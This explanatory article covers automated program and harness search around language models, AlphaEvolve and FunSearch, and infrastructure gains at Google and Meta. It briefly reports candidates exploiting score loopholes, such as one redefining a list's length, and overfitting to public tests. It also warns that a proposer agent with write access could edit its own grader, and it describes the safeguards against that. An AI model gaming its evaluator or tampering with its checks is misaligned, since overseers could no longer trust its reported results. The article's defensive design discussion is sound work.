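# Program and Scaffold Search by AI Systems, and Its Limits at Model Weights

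## What is program and scaffold search?

Program search is a method for improving software automatically. A computer produces many versions of a program, runs each one on test tasks, and builds further versions from those that score best. For most of the method's history the changes were random, but language models now write them. Researchers have also applied the method to AI systems themselves, including the code that surrounds a model while it works and the code that trains and runs models. Scaffold search, or harness search, is program search applied to the code around a model.

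A language model takes in text and produces more text. How it responds depends on its weights, the numbers inside it that are set during training. The model can't open a file or run a command by itself, so other software has to do that. By rewriting that software, developers can change a lot about what the model accomplishes after training without changing its weights.

### A bug-fixing agent and its parts

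A harness, or scaffold, is the code that turns a model's text into actions. It covers prompts, tools, memory and control flow. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, two Google researchers, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), built a small coding agent that repairs bugs in large software projects. Its harness was 142 lines of Python in four files. Its model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, was frozen, meaning that its weights did not change during the experiment.

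One file assembles the model's prompt from instructions, the bug report, and a record of everything so far. The model replies with text that names an action. A control file parses the reply and counts the turns, up to a limit of 12. A third file carries out the action, which can be to run a shell command, view or edit a file, or declare the job finished. The result goes into the record and the next turn begins. The last file is meant to check the work before the run ends, but in the starting version it accepted everything.

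This agent solved 2 of 40 test bugs. In most of the failed runs, it used all 12 turns re-reading long files, whose full contents accumulated in the record. In the rest, it reported that the job was finished without changing a line. Neither kind of failure is good evidence that the model couldn't have fixed the bug.

An automated search then edited the harness. The new version kept only the beginning and end of any output more than two turns old, and displayed files one window at a time. It also did not let the agent finish until it had made an edit, the edited files compiled, and a test run had succeeded. With the same weights, the agent now solved 16 of the 40. The sample is small (a standard 95% interval on 16 out of 40 runs from about 26% to 55%), but the gap between 2 and 16 is too large to put down to chance. An eightfold gain is, however, easier to get from a starting point this low.

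Written instructions did not have the same effect as a check in the code that blocks the exit, which a model can't bypass the way it can ignore a sentence in its prompt. In a separate arm of the experiment, the search could only add rules in plain English, and the first rule it added forbade finishing with an empty or untested change. That agent solved 1 of 40. On one of the two software projects, the share of runs that ended without a proper check rose from 15% to 30%.

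Infrastructure code, the software that trains, runs or schedules models, sits below the harness. Each turn of the bug-fixing agent sends text through Gemini's weights on chips in a data center, using small programs called kernels that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A faster kernel or a better scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to machines) would make each turn cost less to run without changing the weights.

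Training code is hard to classify among infrastructure code because it shapes a model's weights, through the choice of data, learning algorithm and architecture. Editing it changes no existing model, but the next training run with the edited code produces a model with different weights. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, similarly distinguishes a model that rewrites its own weights from one that improves the training pipeline and deployment system, which then produce a better successor.

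### The objective

The proposer is the model or agent that writes new versions of the code, called candidates. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the proposer was mainly Gemini 4 Carbon, a different model from the one fixing the bugs. The evaluator is the program that runs each candidate on a set of tasks and scores it, in this experiment with software tests that the agent could not see. Many systems also keep an archive of earlier candidates and their scores, which the proposer uses to write later ones. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) stores every candidate's source code, scores and full execution logs in folders that the proposer can look through.

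The search set consists of the tasks whose scores guide the search. Shah and Kathrotia used 12 bugs to find faults in the harness and 8 more to decide whether to keep an edit. Both groups guided the search, so both belong to the search set. A held-out test set consists of tasks that are kept out of the search and used only to score the final candidate. The results above come from a held-out test set of 40 bugs, half from the same software project as the search set and half from a different one.

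Lee and colleagues state the goal of the search as a formula. In words, it is to find the harness that gives a fixed model the highest average score over the kind of task it will face. With $S(H)$ for that average:

$$S(H) = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\, r(\tau, x) \;\big|\; M, H \,\big], \qquad H^* = \arg\max_{H}\, S(H)$$

Here $M$ is the frozen model, $H$ a harness, and $H^*$ the best harness. A task $x$ comes from a distribution of tasks, such as the bug reports a project might receive. Running the model inside the harness on that task produces a trajectory $\tau$, the complete record of what the agent did. The model's output is partly random, so the same harness and bug can give different trajectories. The function $r$ scores the trajectory, for example 1 for a repaired bug and 0 for a failure. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and trajectories, and the part after the bar means "with this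 model and this harness". Only $H$ appears under "arg max", so only the harness varies.

Nobody can compute that average, because it covers tasks that don't exist yet, so a search estimates it with the average score on its search set. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates favors lucky candidates. Suppose 60 candidates, about as many as Lee and colleagues evaluate in a typical run, each had a true success rate of 40% and tried 20 bugs once, independently. The best would typically fix about 13, or 65%, and the apparent improvement would be entirely due to chance. Running that candidate on a held-out test set would typically give a score closer to 40%.

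Some searches lack this safeguard. Lee and colleagues searched and reported results on the same benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, arguing that it was too small and too expensive to split. They did inspect the resulting code for text specific to individual tasks. Their score is a fair measure of how well the search did on those 89 tasks, but much weaker evidence of how well it would do on new ones.

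The plain objective also puts no price on running the agent. Shah and Kathrotia therefore add two conditions:

$$\max_{h}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R_x(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[C(\tau)] \le B_{\text{tok}}, \quad \mathcal{G}_{\text{val}}(h, h_0) = 1$$

Here $h$ is again the harness and $R_x$ is the score. $C(\tau)$ is the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) that a run uses, and $B_{\text{tok}}$ is a ceiling on the average, which the researchers set at 110,000 per task. The gate $\mathcal{G}_{\text{val}}$ equals 1 only if the new lines of code execute and the candidate does no worse than the starting harness $h_0$ on the validation bugs. When the researchers dropped both conditions and let the proposer rewrite all four files at once, the resulting harness solved 17 of the 40 held-out bugs, one more than the constrained version, but used nearly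 ten times as many tokens per task.

### How it differs from training, and from just asking

Training also improves a score step by step, but it works on the weights. A training run measures the model's error on examples and calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would alter that error. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This works because weights are continuous quantities. Code changes only in discrete steps and has no gradient, so a search over code has to try a whole new version and score the result.

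Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold. Training moves the agent from $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$ to $(\theta_{t+1}, \Sigma_t)$, and scaffold search moves it to $(\theta_t, \Sigma_{t+1})$. They say scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to undo, while weight changes cost more and affect the model's behavior broadly. Scaffold search cannot fix every failure. If the tools work, the relevant information reaches the model, and every attempt still fails on the substance of the problem, Shah and Kathrotia attribute the failure to the model and advise against searching for a better scaffold.

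Scaffold search also tests the code a model proposes, whereas a single request for better code yields one untested candidate. In the bug-fixing experiment, one of the proposer's edits raised the turn limit from 12 to 18, which seems sensible for an agent that kept running out of turns. The score jumped on the 12 development bugs but fell on the 8 validation bugs, and token use exceeded its ceiling, so the gate rejected the edit. Someone who had simply asked a model for better code might well have kept it.

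Asking a model many times and keeping the best answer adds testing and selection, but the model doesn't see its earlier attempts. Lee and colleagues ran this as a control on a text-classification problem, with the same number of evaluations as their full search. The best harness from repeated asking reached 44.2% accuracy, against 56.7% for the search. Both figures come from the search set, so they are probably too high, but the gap suggests that access to earlier attempts helped.

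None of this makes the loop recursive self-improvement, in which gains in a system make it better at producing further gains. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) cautions that repeated optimization alone does not establish it. In the bug-fixing experiment, for example, the search improved the harness around Gemini 3.8 Flash but did not improve Gemini 4 Carbon, the model that wrote the edits.

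### Ancestry

Program and scaffold search descends directly from genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs, alters them by random mutation and by swapping parts between pairs, and breeds from the ones that score best. Random edits mostly break code, however. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted up to five bugs in a short function and counted how often a single edit repaired all of them. With five bugs, random mutation failed in all 100,000 trials, while a small language model trained on code changes from GitHub managed the repair. Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024), in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, later formalized a version that carries out the operators of genetic programming by prompting a model. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve applied evolution with language models to mathematics and algorithms. Search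 over whole harnesses came later. Lee and colleagues think it became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had become good enough to propose candidates. All of these methods test whether a change helps, whereas an older line of theoretical work, which includes the Gödel machine, required a mathematical proof that it would.

### Influence and authority

Lehman and colleagues used search to produce hundreds of thousands of working programs for simulated walking robots, then trained a model on those programs. The search therefore affected weights, but it could not start the training, which was the researchers' decision.

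Authority is permission to make a change without another party's approval. Influence is any effect on which changes happen. In the bug-fixing experiment, the proposer had much influence but no authority over the harness, because each edit had to pass a gate designed by the researchers. The gate was a program to which they had delegated the decision, within limits they chose. The proposer had neither influence nor authority over Gemini's weights.

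Ren and colleagues draw a related distinction between an agent that induces a change indirectly, for example by generating data that a separate procedure trains on, and an agent that makes a change directly by editing its own scaffold. This distinction describes how a change is made but doesn't specify who must approve it. An agent that edits a file directly may still need a reviewer's consent before the edit takes effect, and someone else may be able to cancel a training run even if the agent supplied all the data.

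An agent that is only meant to propose candidates can accidentally gain the power to approve them. If it can write to the folder that holds the scoring program, it can edit that program to pass any candidate. Shah and Kathrotia therefore require that the editable harness never control its own permissions, its grader or its audit logs. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well coding agents improve other agents, likewise separates the agent that proposes edits from the evaluation infrastructure and denies that agent access to the test data. It also lists the fixed model among the restrictions on the search, which means that frozen weights are a rule someone has to impose and enforce.

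A reviewer who approves every proposal without reading it has only formal authority, and the proposer's influence then determines nearly every decision. Authority over weights is also separate from authority over release, which is the decision to put a model or a new version of it into use. An engineer may have permission to start a training run but not to release the resulting model.

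## How does one round of proposing, testing and selecting work?

A program search repeats one cycle hundreds or thousands of times. It picks some earlier programs, has a model change one of them, runs the result and stores it with its score. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a good example because the company has described it in detail and several open versions exist. It grew out of FunSearch, a simpler system from 2023.

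### FunSearch

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three in a line, on a grid with three positions along each dimension. The problem is to find the largest one, and mathematicians know its exact size only up to six dimensions. The method suits this problem because checking a proposed cap set is easy but finding a bigger one is very hard.

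The researchers wrote most of the program. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The search could change only the function that sets each point's priority, which at first gave every point the same priority. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the opening line of a third. A frozen Google code model called Codey wrote the rest. An evaluator ran the new version, and FunSearch discarded it if it crashed, took too long or produced an invalid set.

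In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. But only 4 of 140 runs found one that large, and the paper's results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

It helps to search for a program that builds the set, rather than the set itself, because short code can describe a very large object. In a related problem, a few lines of code generated a set of 237,984 vectors. People can also read the code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed a symmetry in one of the programs, restricted the next search to symmetric sets, and improved on their own result.

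*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the system of that name with its predecessor, FunSearch. FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed a test that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve edits whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and its tests can run for hours on specialized chips. It needs thousands of samples rather than millions, and it benefits from stronger models, which FunSearch did not. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company has also used the system on its own data centers and chips.

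### What a person supplies

AlphaEvolve needs a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program can be very crude, but it has to run. Special comment lines mark the blocks that the search may edit, and the rest stays unchanged. The evaluator may return several scores. AlphaEvolve always tries to raise them, so the evaluator returns the negative of any quantity that should go down, such as running time.

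Google now offers AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the models, the archive and the software that builds prompts, while the customer designs and implements the evaluator. The customer's machine collects a candidate and a one-time token, runs the candidate, and returns the scores with the same token.

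Much of the advice in Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* concerns the evaluator, which should always give the same code the same score. Before the search begins, customers should test the evaluator on deliberately broken programs to confirm that it catches them. They should also set a time limit of at most 30 minutes and give any candidate that exceeds it a large negative score. The reference also advises against starting with a program that is already close to optimal, since that leaves the search little room to improve it.

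### From parent to child

Novikov and colleagues illustrate a round with a program that trains a small image classifier. The marked blocks contain the classifier's design and training settings. The evaluator trains the classifier and measures its accuracy.

The system first draws programs from the archive. One is the parent, which the model will edit, and the others serve as examples. In the illustration, the parent classifies 86.2% of test images correctly, and an earlier program classifies 79.6%.

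Next, the system builds a prompt containing both programs with their scores, instructions for formatting the answer, and a request for a new idea. Users can add equations or whole research papers. A model can also write part of the instructions, which the system can evolve in a separate archive.

The model replies with a short explanation and a set of edits. Each edit quotes the exact lines to remove and gives their replacements. Here the model proposes doubling the network from three blocks of layers to six. It also changes the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the classifier's weights during training, to one that discourages large weights. If the program is very short, AlphaEvolve can have the model rewrite all of it.

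The system applies the edits to the parent to produce a child. The evaluator trains and scores the new classifier. The child then enters the archive with its scores, and the system may pick it as a parent in a later round. The classifier gets new weights in every round because the search edits its training code. The weights of the Gemini models that write the edits don't change.

In simplified form, the loop is:

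```
archive = [starting program and its scores]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = sample(archive)
    prompt = build_prompt(problem, parent, examples)
    edit   = model(prompt)
    child  = apply(edit, parent)
    scores = evaluate(child)
    if child is valid:
        add (child, scores) to archive
return the best program in archive
```

The real system runs many rounds at once, so a slow test in one doesn't hold up the others. On the cloud service, a search produces 100 programs by default and 100,000 at most, with up to 30 in progress at a time. Running more rounds in parallel saves time but not money. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that searches with 20 parallel threads beat a known mathematical bound much sooner than searches with 2, but used more model calls in total.

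The original AlphaEvolve used two models to propose candidates. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and supplied most of them, and Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally suggested a better one. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per token read and a thirtieth as much per token written. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still far cheaper overall, and beating the published bound cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Searches that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than searches that mixed in a cheap one. The researchers guess that the weaker model adds variety.

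### Keeping a varied archive

The simplest rule is to always edit the best program so far, but the search can then get stuck on a program that every small change makes worse. A program with a lower score might use an approach with more room to improve. Novikov and colleagues report that a procedure for finding faster matrix multiplication algorithms took 15 successive mutations to develop. A search that kept only the highest-scoring program could easily have lost one of those steps.

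One remedy is to split the archive into islands, separate populations that evolve on their own and occasionally exchange members. In FunSearch, every island started with a copy of the same program. Each prompt drew its two programs from a single island, and the new program went back to that island. To replace populations that got stuck, the system emptied the half of the islands whose best programs scored lowest every four hours. It then restarted each emptied island with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

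FunSearch also kept variety within each island. It grouped programs that had identical scores on every test input, since these probably do much the same thing, and chose a group before choosing a program. The probability of choosing group $i$ was

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where $s_i$ is the group's overall score, the sum runs over all groups on the island, and $T$ is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. Take two groups that score 10 and 9. At $T = 1$, FunSearch would choose the better one 73% of the time, and at $T = 0.25$ it would choose it 98% of the time. The temperature fell as an island filled up and periodically jumped back, so the search alternated between trying many groups and concentrating on the best. Within a group, FunSearch favored shorter programs.

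MAP-Elites, another method, sorts programs into categories by some feature other than the score and keeps the best program in each category. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. Suppose the categories are short, medium and long. If the best short program scores 60 and two long programs score 70 and 80, MAP-Elites keeps the short program and drops the long one that scored 70, even though that program scored higher than the short one. AlphaEvolve's archive draws on both islands and MAP-Elites.

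Scoring programs on several measures can have a similar effect. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing for several measures often improved results on the one they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples to work from.

Open versions of AlphaEvolve differ mainly in this part of the loop. OpenEvolve keeps an archive in the style of MAP-Elites. ShinkaEvolve, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin released in 2025, aims to use fewer samples by rejecting candidates that aren't novel enough and by routing prompts among several models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) uses islands and can run on open-weight models. It reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, and beating OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9. The second comparison is more informative because all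 three systems ran with the same budget, whereas the comparison with AlphaEvolve relied on published figures alone.

### Testing in stages

Testing a candidate often takes more computing than writing it. AlphaEvolve can spend on the order of 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. To avoid spending that much on candidates that a short test could rule out, it lets users arrange tests in order of difficulty and moves a candidate on only if it does well enough on the earlier tests.

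Suppose a search has 100 candidates and 200 test tasks. Running every candidate on every task takes 20,000 task runs. A staged version could look like this:

| Stage | Candidates | Tasks for each | Task runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 more | 2,500 |
| 3 | 5 | 140 more | 700 |
| Total | | | 4,200 |

The five finalists have still done all 200 tasks, but the whole process costs about a fifth as much.

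The first stage saves task runs but discards some good candidates, because ten tasks give only a rough estimate of how good a program is. If 99 candidates each have a true success rate of 40% and one has a rate of 50%, the better one will miss the top half at the first stage a little more than a quarter of the time. Letting 70 candidates through instead of 50 would cut that risk to about one in eight but raise the total to 5,200 task runs.

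A second risk is that a candidate may really be worse than its rivals and still lead to something better. A longer first test wouldn't remove this risk. The larger image classifier might do badly at first because its training settings were chosen for a smaller network, and a later edit could fix the settings and produce the best program of the search. If the first stage discards the larger network, the search never tries that edit, and nobody can tell from the final scores what the search missed.

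### What the edits turn out to be

A final score doesn't show whether a search found a new idea or only adjusted some numbers. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined the full records of 121 searches to find out. The searches used four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming, and each search ran for 100 rounds. A language model labeled every edit with one or more of nine types. Its labels exactly matched a human's for 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits.

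The most common type of edit was tuning, which means changing numbers in the code, such as a step size, but it wasn't the type most likely to help. The odds that an edit raised the score were 1.55 times as high if it changed the program's overall structure, 1.61 times as high if it made the code more efficient, and 3.58 times as high if it added an outside software library. The last figure is the least certain because it rests on 104 edits and outside libraries were the only category in which the model's labels agreed poorly with the human's.

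The searches also put back code they had deleted. In the median search, about 30% of the lines that edits added were identical to lines that earlier edits had deleted from the same program's ancestors, usually about five rounds before. That share grew during 118 of the 121 searches. An identical line isn't always a repeated idea, because a common line of code can come and go with unrelated changes. Still, a model that is shown only a few programs in its prompt has no record of what earlier rounds tried and dropped.

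Pelleriti and colleagues then asked how much of the gain on mathematical problems came from tuning. They took programs from partway through a search and adjusted only the numbers in them, using 24 tries of a standard optimization method. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the original search's final best score. In the most extreme case, the search had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

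So a method using far fewer resources could have done most of the work of the later rounds in these searches. The search as a whole may still have been necessary, because the tuning started from programs that the search had written. The sample is small, the searches were short by AlphaEvolve's standards, and AlphaEvolve was not among the four systems.

The researchers reran the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. The paper takes this as evidence that the gains are broadly reproducible. I would be more cautious, because the 76% measures the whole score rather than the improvement, and the parent program may already have scored that much.

 

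On the competitive programming problems, the searches had access only to public tests, while the competition's organizers judged entries on private ones. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems that Pelleriti and colleagues rescored, meaning their public scores improved without a matching gain on the private tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve's edits gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better public score.

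### Specifying the goal

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and report that preparing each one took up to a few hours on average. Much of the skill is in choosing what kind of program to ask for. For most problems, they asked for a program that searches for a good mathematical object within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, starting from the best one found so far, rather than a program that builds the object directly. One slow call to a model then produces a program that runs millions of quick trials.

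Small changes in the problem statement could also greatly affect the results. One problem asked for the smallest possible Nikodym set, a set of points in a finite plane that satisfies a condition about lines. The plane has $q^2$ points, and without hints AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of $q \log q$ of them. The researchers then told it, without saying how, that it was possible to leave out about $q^{3/2}$, a much larger number when $q$ is large. AlphaEvolve immediately began to find sets that left out on the order of $q^{3/2}$ points. Someone can give this kind of hint only if they already know, or correctly guess, how good the answer can be.

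In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems. In three months, the mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 each. A typical user started a short run, saw what went wrong, changed the setup and tried again before committing to a run of several days. The researchers call this process "intentmaking" because users worked out what they wanted partly by seeing how the system responded to their first attempt to describe it.

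One mathematician wanted to slice all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible. The number of hyperplanes was a poor score because it changes only in whole steps, so it didn't show whether the search was getting closer to the next one. The mathematician asked whether the score could include partial credit, and a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested rewarding a smaller number of hyperplanes that sliced almost all the edges. The mathematician warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. The team member then proposed allowing missed edges but penalizing them heavily, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions while complete ones still scored higher.

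Participants also worked to close loopholes. One candidate raised its score by redefining the length of a list. An automated critic checked each setup for known loopholes before the search began, but new ones often appeared during the runs.

The study can't show how much effort AlphaEvolve saves overall, because it comes from AlphaEvolve's own developers, who were on hand to help, and it had no comparison group. It does put the figure of a few hours in context, since Google's in-house experts had spent many months learning which problem statements worked, and the interface that the 11 mathematicians used had much of that knowledge built in. Georgiev and colleagues likewise say they got better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice, and that it did much better when the user was an expert in the problem.

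## What has code search improved in AI infrastructure?

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had improved four parts of Google's computing systems: the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centers, a kernel that helps train Gemini, a kernel that helps run a finished model, and a circuit in an AI chip. The figures all come from Google, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements because the results depend on Google's workloads and hardware. Google did describe how it checked each change, and some checks were much stronger than others.

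### Assigning jobs to machines

Google's scheduler, Borg, has to find a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory for each job. If earlier jobs have taken all of a machine's processors but only half of its memory, no further job fits, and the rest of the memory sits idle until one of those jobs ends. A scheduler that avoids such mismatches can run more jobs on the same machines.

Borg first rules out the machines that don't have room and then ranks the others, partly by a formula. AlphaEvolve started from the formula in use and arrived at a new one, which Novikov and colleagues published in full:

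$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. Borg gives priority to machines with higher scores, meaning scores closer to zero. The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal and to more when they differ, so a machine scores highest when the job would take equal shares of both free resources.

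For example, a job might need 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, so $c$ and $m$ are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 5 cores and 160 gigabytes free, so $c$ is 0.8, $m$ is 0.1 and the score is about −9. The formula ranks the first machine higher. On the second, the job would leave 144 gigabytes of memory free but only one core, so much of that memory would probably go unused.

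AlphaEvolve tested its candidate formulas in a simulator built on past workloads. The engineers then tried the best one on recent workloads the search had not seen. It beat the existing formula, so they installed it across all of Google's data centers, where later measurements matched the simulator's results. On average, the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and it had been in use for more than a year by May 2025, according to the announcement by Novikov and colleagues. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad one could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it.

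This is the best supported of the four results because it passed a held-out test and then worked in real use. However, Novikov and colleagues don't explain how they estimated what the old formula would have wasted over the same period. Once the new formula was running everywhere, no machines remained for a direct comparison, and ordinary changes in workload could easily hide an effect of 0.7%.

Google had already automated some of this work. According to *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025), Google regularly tunes Borg's numerical settings with a tool called Vizier and can test scheduling methods on saved states of real machine clusters. AlphaEvolve could change the form of the formula as well as the numbers in it. Novikov and colleagues report that the evolved code performed better than a neural network trained with reinforcement learning and was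 easier to read and debug.

### Why a 23% faster kernel saved 1%

The matrices in a large model are too big for a chip's fastest memory, so a kernel multiplies them in smaller pieces called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the available memory and whatever else the chip is doing. Google's experts had written a rule to choose tile sizes for one of the kernels used to train Gemini, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one.

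The evaluator timed every candidate on real TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. The engineers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users to make the tests realistic. They used half of these shapes to guide the search and held out the rest. The search could change the tile sizes but not the multiplication itself, so a bad candidate would run slowly but still give correct results.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues describe the 23% as an average across all kernels, so it may include shapes that were used to guide the search. Google also claims a saving in labor, but its estimates differ. The white paper says days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering, while the announcement says they replaced weeks of it.

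The gap between 23% and 1% comes from how little of the training run the kernel takes up. If a kernel accounts for a fraction $f$ of the run and becomes $s$ times as fast, the fraction of total time saved is

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If "23% faster" means that the kernel runs at 1.23 times its old speed, it takes 18.7% less time. For that to shorten the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5.3% of the run (0.01/0.187). If the phrase means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its share was about 4.3%. The published 1% is a round number, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower than either figure.

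The other 95% or so of the run takes as long as before, so even an instantaneous kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%. Computer scientists call this limit on overall gains Amdahl's law. The table gives the total time saved for kernels with larger shares of the run.

| Kernel's share of the run | 1.23 times as fast | Twice as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5% |
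| 20% | 3.7% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 25% | 50% |

Even a 1% saving would be worth about \$1 million on a run that cost \$100 million, and every later run that used the same kernel would benefit too.

Savings can also accumulate. Ten changes that each removed 1% of the remaining time would save about 9.6% in total ($1 - 0.99^{10}$), so the same hardware could do about 10.6% more training. This assumes that the changes don't overlap, but two improvements to the same kernel might fix the same delay. The tenth saving may also be much harder to find than the first.

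### An attention kernel and a chip circuit

The third result concerns FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each part of a text to the others. Google's engineers write the FlashAttention kernel in a fairly readable language, and a compiler translates it into lower-level instructions for the chip. AlphaEvolve edited the compiler's output, which engineers don't usually modify because it is hard to read and already highly optimized.

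The kernel became 32% faster ("up to" 32.5% in the announcement), and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. This search could have broken the calculation, so the evaluator compared each candidate with the original on random inputs. Because random inputs can miss a rare error, human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

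These figures apply to one configuration of one model on GPUs, the graphics chips that run many AI models. Google hasn't said what share of that model's running time attention took, so outsiders can't calculate the overall gain. If attention took a fifth of the time, a 32% faster kernel would cut the total by about 5%. Google reports putting the scheduling formula and the tiling rule into production, but doesn't say whether it did the same with the attention kernel.

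The fourth result is a change to a TPU's design. Engineers describe circuits in a language called Verilog, and AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit used in matrix multiplication. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked without them, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But the white paper, unlike the announcement, mentions that the software that turns Verilog into a detailed circuit independently found the same saving. So the finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve, although finding such savings early may help the designers.

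In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing TPUs. They also reported that it had improved Spanner, Google's distributed database. Spanner writes more data to storage than its users submit, partly because it keeps reorganizing what it has stored, and AlphaEvolve reduced the ratio of data written to data submitted by 20%. In another project, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of frequently needed data. Similar work had taken people months. The update describes more uses than the 2025 white paper but doesn't explain how Google tested them.

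### Encryption code on TPUs

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but it requires roughly 100 to 100,000 times as much computation and memory. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, researchers from Google and Georgia Tech used AlphaEvolve to speed up encryption kernels that experts had already optimized.

Within 24 hours on 100 TPUs, the search cut the time for a central operation called bootstrapping from 10 milliseconds to 4. Two operations in a different encryption scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The largest single improvement nearly halved the previous version's time by deleting a step that converted numbers to another format. The step was unnecessary because the numbers ranged only from 0 to 255, and their existing format could represent them well enough.

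The researchers first asked AlphaEvolve to speed up polynomial multiplication in isolation, but this did not make the complete operation faster. They then let it edit a larger block of code and scored each candidate on the time for the whole bootstrapping operation, which fell from 10 milliseconds to 5.6. Amdahl's law is one possible reason the first attempt failed. Another is that time spent moving data between parts of the system can cancel out a local gain, a problem the researchers describe as persistent in this field.

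The evaluator checked correctness by encrypting random inputs, running the candidate, decrypting the output and comparing it with the right answer. It also rejected settings that would have weakened the encryption. The researchers had to expand one test after finding that it missed some cases. Incomplete tests have also led to false claims about faster kernels elsewhere. A programmer reviewed the best program before adding it to the library.

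Outsiders can check this result more easily than the 0.7% or 1% figures. The researchers link to three of the changes in Jaxite, an open-source library, and anyone can rent the same type of TPU from Google.

### Kernel search at Meta

Meta has a similar system for the models that choose which ads people see. Its engineering post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that new kernels let one ads model handle over 60% more requests on Nvidia GPUs and another model train over 25% faster on MTIA, Meta's own AI chip.

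These whole-model gains are much larger than Gemini's 1%. If the first model handles 60% more requests in the same time, each request takes 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of the time it used to, a saving of 37.5%. The old kernels must therefore have taken at least 37.5% of the original time. If the new kernels were four times as fast, the old ones must have taken half of it.

Ads models may have had more room for improvement. They use many unusual operations that chip makers' standard libraries don't cover, while AlphaEvolve started from a rule that experts had designed for one important kernel. Meta says the baseline model in its Nvidia comparison already had highly optimized kernels, so the baseline wasn't obviously weak. But Meta has more than 1,500 ad-ranking models, and it reports these gains for two of them without giving an average.

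The system described in *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by the Meta team that built it, scores each candidate kernel by dividing the running time of a standard version, produced by the PyTorch compiler, by the candidate's running time. A kernel that crashes or gives wrong answers gets zero. The paper reports that individual kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch versions. The highest figure is for one operation on MTIA and may partly reflect a slow standard version on a new chip.

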